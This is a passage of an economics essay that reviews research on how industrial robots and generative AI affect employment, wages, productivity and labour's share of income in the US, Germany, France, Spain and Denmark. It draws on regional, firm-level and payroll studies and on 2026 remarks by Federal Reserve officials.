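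The zones that later got the most robots had followed similar trends to the other zones between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that they were simply in long-term decline. Wages fell mainly in the bottom third of the distribution, but among people without a college degree the losses extended much further up.

When Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their study period to 2014, employment fell less per robot, by 0.25 percentage points, but wages fell more, by 1.13%. They suggest that lower wages may have brought some of the jobs back.

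Investment in information technology had no such effect on jobs or wages. This seems to conflict with the same economists' later study of wage inequality, which counts specialised software as a form of automation. But information technology also includes email and spreadsheets, which help people do their work, so its average effect could be harmless even if some programs replace workers.

### What a comparison of regions leaves out

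These losses are all relative to other regions. Suppose two regions have the same number of workers and the same wage, but only one has car plants. Robots lower wages there by 3% by reducing factory jobs and local spending. They also make cars cheaper and raise national income, which increases real wages by the same amount in both regions.

| Change in real wages | Small common gain | Large common gain |
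|---|---|---|
| Gain common to both regions | +0.5% | +2.0% |
| Region with car plants, overall | −2.5% | −1.0% |
| Region without car plants, overall | +0.5% | +2.0% |
| Difference between the regions | −3.0 points | −3.0 points |
| National average | −1.0% | +0.5% |

A researcher comparing the two regions would find the same 3-point loss in both columns, even though robots lowered the average wage in one column and raised it in the other. Adding more regions would not help, because a gain that reaches every region equally creates no difference between them.

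The comparison can also understate the damage. If people who lose factory jobs move to the other region and compete for work there, wages fall there too, and the wage gap between the regions shrinks.

Acemoglu and Restrepo use a model to estimate the effects that robots have across the whole country, through cheaper goods and through capital income that households everywhere share. They assume that a robot does the work of three people and reduces costs by about 30%. With these effects included, they estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%, while raising capital income by 1.87%.

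The model in effect adds back a common wage gain of about 0.35%. If the true gain was more than 0.77%, robots raised the average American wage. Acemoglu and Restrepo rightly advise more caution about the national figures than about the local ones, because the national figures depend on assumptions about trade between regions and on how easily firms can get robots installed.

By either estimate, robots' effect on pay is small compared with the gap between pay and productivity. In the Economic Policy Institute's index, typical pay fell about 14% relative to productivity between the business-cycle peaks of 1990 and 2007. Even the local estimate of 0.77% is about a twentieth of that. But robots are only one kind of automation, and low earners lost more than the average.

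### Across countries, and in Germany

Graetz and Michaels (2018), in *Robots at Work*, compared industries in 17 countries and found more favourable results. They estimate that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to productivity growth between 1993 and 2007, raising productivity by roughly 5% over the whole period. They used differences in how well robots suit particular tasks to separate the effect of robots from other changes in an industry. Robots did not significantly reduce total employment, but the share of work done by low-skilled people fell.

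They also find that robots lowered output prices. Buyers everywhere benefit from this, including those in places with no robots, so it is one of the gains that a regional comparison misses.

The size of the productivity gain matters a great deal for average pay. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, the robots that America added raised productivity by only 0.33%, and only in industries whose products are traded between regions. Western Europe added 1.6 robots per thousand workers and the United States added one, a difference far too small to explain the gap between the 0.33% and 5% estimates. If the 5% estimate is closer to the truth, there was much more for workers to share. But it too comes from comparing industries that used more robots with those that used fewer, so it can miss effects common to all of them.

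Germany had many more robots than the United States, yet its total employment did not fall. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) find in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* that new service jobs fully made up for the jobs lost in manufacturing. Their data cover the job histories of all German employees except civil servants (slides for *Adjusting to Robots*, 2018), so they could follow individual workers as well as compare 402 counties.

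In Germany, each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs between 1994 and 2014. The total of 275,000 was almost 23% of the decline in the country's manufacturing employment. But few people lost a job because of robots. Factory workers in the most affected industries were more likely to stay with their employer, often in a different role. Young people were affected most, because factories hired fewer of them.

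Workers kept their jobs, but some earned less. *German Robots* (2017), an earlier version of the research, found that earnings fell mainly for medium-skilled machine operators, while highly skilled managers gained. Robots raised productivity but not wages, so they lowered labour's share of income. This is some of the most direct evidence that a technology can widen the gap between pay and productivity without reducing employment.

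German unions and works councils may have accepted smaller raises in return for job security, which would explain why robots hurt wages more than employment. This bargaining may also explain part of the fall in labour's share. The same robots could have affected pay differently in a country where workers had either more or less power.

### Firms that adopt robots and their rivals

Firms that buy robots usually hire more people. This surprises many readers of the regional studies, but the two findings are compatible.

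Suppose two firms in an industry each employ 100 people. One buys robots, cuts its prices and grows to 110 workers. The other loses customers and shrinks to 80. The industry has lost 10 jobs, but a comparison of the two firms suggests that robots created 30.

Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, studied 55,390 French manufacturing firms, of which only 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015. The adopters were large and accounted for a fifth of manufacturing employment. Their employment grew by about 11% relative to other firms, while their labour share fell by about 4 percentage points. Their competitors shrank, and across industries a 20-percentage-point increase in the share of activity at robot-using firms went with a 3.2% fall in employment.

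The labour share of French manufacturing fell by more than the change within the typical firm that automated would suggest, because the firms that automated were large and grew faster than their rivals. Automation may therefore explain part of the apparent rise of dominant firms.

In *Robots and Firms* (2021), Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka found a similar pattern among Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20% to 25% within four years and employment by about 10%, while the share of their costs that went to labour fell by 5 to 7 percentage points. Firms without robots lost jobs to those that had them.

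Firms that bought robots were already doing better than other firms beforehand. Researchers can control for size and past growth, but a firm that expects a large order may both buy robots and hire staff to fill it. Comparing it with a firm that expects no such order overstates the robots' contribution to employment.

In *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, Anders Humlum uses an economy-wide model built around Danish firm data to estimate that robots raised average real wages by 0.8% but lowered those of production workers in manufacturing by about 5%. Acemoglu and Restrepo, by contrast, estimate a negative average effect. Both estimates depend on a model for the effects that reach everyone, so the sign of robots' effect on average pay remains uncertain, but the loss for production workers is much better established.

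### AI and earnings in Denmark

The most precise evidence on AI and pay also comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 workers in 2023 and 2024 about their use of AI chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots seemed likely to be useful, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers.

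Humlum and Vestergaard found that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations they studied, and they could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time, and a matching 3% rise in pay would have been detectable. Humlum and Vestergaard estimate that only 3% to 7% of the productivity gain reached workers as higher earnings, or a raise of 0.1% to 0.2%.

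This is weak rent sharing, but workers may still benefit once most of them use AI. When every accountant gets faster, firms may compete harder for them, or fees may fall and clients keep most of the gain. Comparing users with non-users would miss much of this, for the same reason that comparing regions does.

Danish pay also responds slowly because collective agreements cover much of the workforce. The study covers chatbots from 2023 and 2024, which could do far less than the tools firms can buy now.

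### Young workers in the United States

American payroll data are more worrying. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied records from the payroll company ADP up to July 2025. They found that after generative AI began to spread in late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to it fell 13% relative to less exposed ones. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Young people's employment fell more in occupations where AI tends to do the work itself than in those where it mainly assists.

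The 13% figure adjusts for anything that affected a whole firm. For example, if a company stopped hiring because its sales fell, it should have hired fewer young receptionists and young programmers alike, so the comparison removes that effect.

The design cannot control for shocks that hit particular occupations. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic, and higher interest rates then made new software projects less attractive. A bank that cancelled such a project would have cut its programmers and kept its tellers, whether or not it used AI. The decline also began when few firms had done much with AI, so AI probably does not explain all of it.

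The 13% figure also compares employment in more and less exposed occupations, so it does not mean that 13% of these young people were out of work. If someone who cannot find a programming job becomes a nurse instead, an exposed occupation has one fewer worker and a less exposed one has one more. The difference between the two groups grows by two jobs, although total employment has not changed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that pay changed much less than employment. Average pay can be misleading, because hiring fewer beginners raises it even if no one gets a raise, as the loss of low-paid jobs did in 2020.

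*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, 2025), another American study, compares firms instead of occupations. It identifies firms that had advertised for people to bring generative AI into their work. From early 2023, junior employment at these firms fell relative to other firms, mainly because they hired fewer junior workers, while senior employment kept growing. These firms differ from others in many ways, so this is supporting evidence, not independent proof.

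The pattern resembles the effect of robots in Germany, where people who already had jobs kept them but new entrants found fewer openings. If AI has the same effect, it could take years to show up in typical pay, because young workers are a small part of the workforce and many of them would mainly lose out by starting their careers more slowly.

The wider labour market had not changed much by late 2025. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, 2025) found no clear disruption in the mix of occupations since the release of ChatGPT. This does not contradict the payroll studies, because a fall in hiring that mostly affects people in their early twenties can easily be too small to show up in a measure of the whole workforce.

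A year later, the Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr took a similar view in a November 2026 speech at Yale. He said there had been "relatively little displacement of workers by AI" so far, and significant evidence that it made some workers more productive (quoted in IANS, 2026). Reuters (2026) reports that he also saw signs of AI replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones.

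### Has AI raised American productivity?

American productivity grew no faster over the year to the third quarter of 2026 than its average rate since the end of 2019, although AI use spread rapidly during those years. If AI had become a large source of growth, productivity growth should have risen, unless other sources weakened at the same time.

Gregory Daco of EY-Parthenon thinks most of the productivity gains so far came from sources other than AI. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, attributes them to a decade of ordinary automation, capital spending and restrained hiring after the pandemic. Longer-standing strengths may also matter. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) attribute America's lead over other rich countries to its research and to how easily new firms can enter markets and workers can move to better firms.

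The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment* reports that most studies of the whole economy find limited evidence that AI has significantly affected productivity growth. Even firms that find AI useful report few transformative gains. The bank suggests that it may be too early to see a significant effect, because many firms are still learning to use the tools and have not yet reorganised their work around them.

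How much AI raises productivity depends on how much time it saves. As a rough calculation, suppose that AI users do 40% of all paid work and save 3% of their time, as the Danish workers reported. If they use all of that time to produce more, output per hour rises once, by about 1.2%. Net productivity has grown about a percentage point a year faster since late 2022 than between 2007 and 2019, which adds up to roughly 4% of extra growth over four years. AI would then explain at most about three tenths of that extra growth.

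If the newest tools save 10% of users' time, the same calculation gives 4%, enough to explain all of it. A contribution that large is unlikely over the whole period, because the early tools saved less time and fewer people used them. But the Danish figure does not prove that AI's contribution is still small.

Bove (2026), in *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient*, compares AI today with computers in the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow joked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The headline goes a little too far, since American productivity has been growing at a healthy rate. But nobody has clearly shown from the national figures that any of that growth came from AI.

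The AI investment boom adds less to output than its size suggests, because many of the servers are imported. Roytburg cites figures showing that net imports of large computers, the category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server raises investment and imports by the same amount. Since GDP subtracts imports, the purchase leaves GDP unchanged, and the server adds to output only when someone uses it.

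Philip Jefferson, the Federal Reserve's vice chair, also expects most of the gains to come later. In a speech on 13 November 2026, he said AI could raise the economy's capacity "substantially but gradually", and that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain (quoted in *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure*, EconoTimes, 2026).

### Could AI have lowered the labour share?

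Most of the fall in the labour share happened before generative AI existed. The share fell nine points between the 1990s and its 2026 low, but it had mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so AI could have contributed only to the last one to four points.

AI might have lowered labour's share of income without replacing anyone, because data centres employ very few people. Suppose labour's share is 5% in data centres and 54% in the rest of the economy. If data centres grow from 0.5% to 1.5% of total output, the overall labour share falls by about half a point, even if no worker loses a job or takes a pay cut. This effect has probably been small so far, since Liberty Street Economics found that shifts between industries contributed no more than usual to the change in labour's share after the pandemic, but it could grow quickly if computing does.

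AI spending may also have reduced real pay by raising prices. Schneider (2026), in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, reports Jefferson's view that investment in data centres and computing equipment is pushing up demand and inflation. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Federal Reserve's chair, Kevin Warsh, hope instead that an AI productivity boom will bring prices down. Both views could prove right at different times. AI spending is a plausible contributor, along with oil, to the rise in prices that left American real pay flat in 2026, though Jefferson did not estimate the size of its effect.

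Barr describes a longer-term risk that a few companies will own the best AI and charge a high price for it. Their owners could then keep most of the gains, and labour's share would continue to fall. If competition instead turns AI into what he calls "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", small businesses could use it to grow and the gains would spread. He said competition has so far kept access fairly broad.

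Daco is more pessimistic, and told Roytburg that the labour share could fall below 50%. In the 1990s a few leading firms also gained first, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages followed. He sees no guarantee that the gains from AI will spread as quickly. Unemployment was also very low in the late 1990s, so cheaper software may explain only part of the rise in wages.

In the task model, larger savings from AI are better for average pay, but a lower price for AI also makes it profitable to automate more tasks. Competition between AI companies therefore makes a rise in average pay more likely, but it doesn't protect the workers whose tasks AI takes over.
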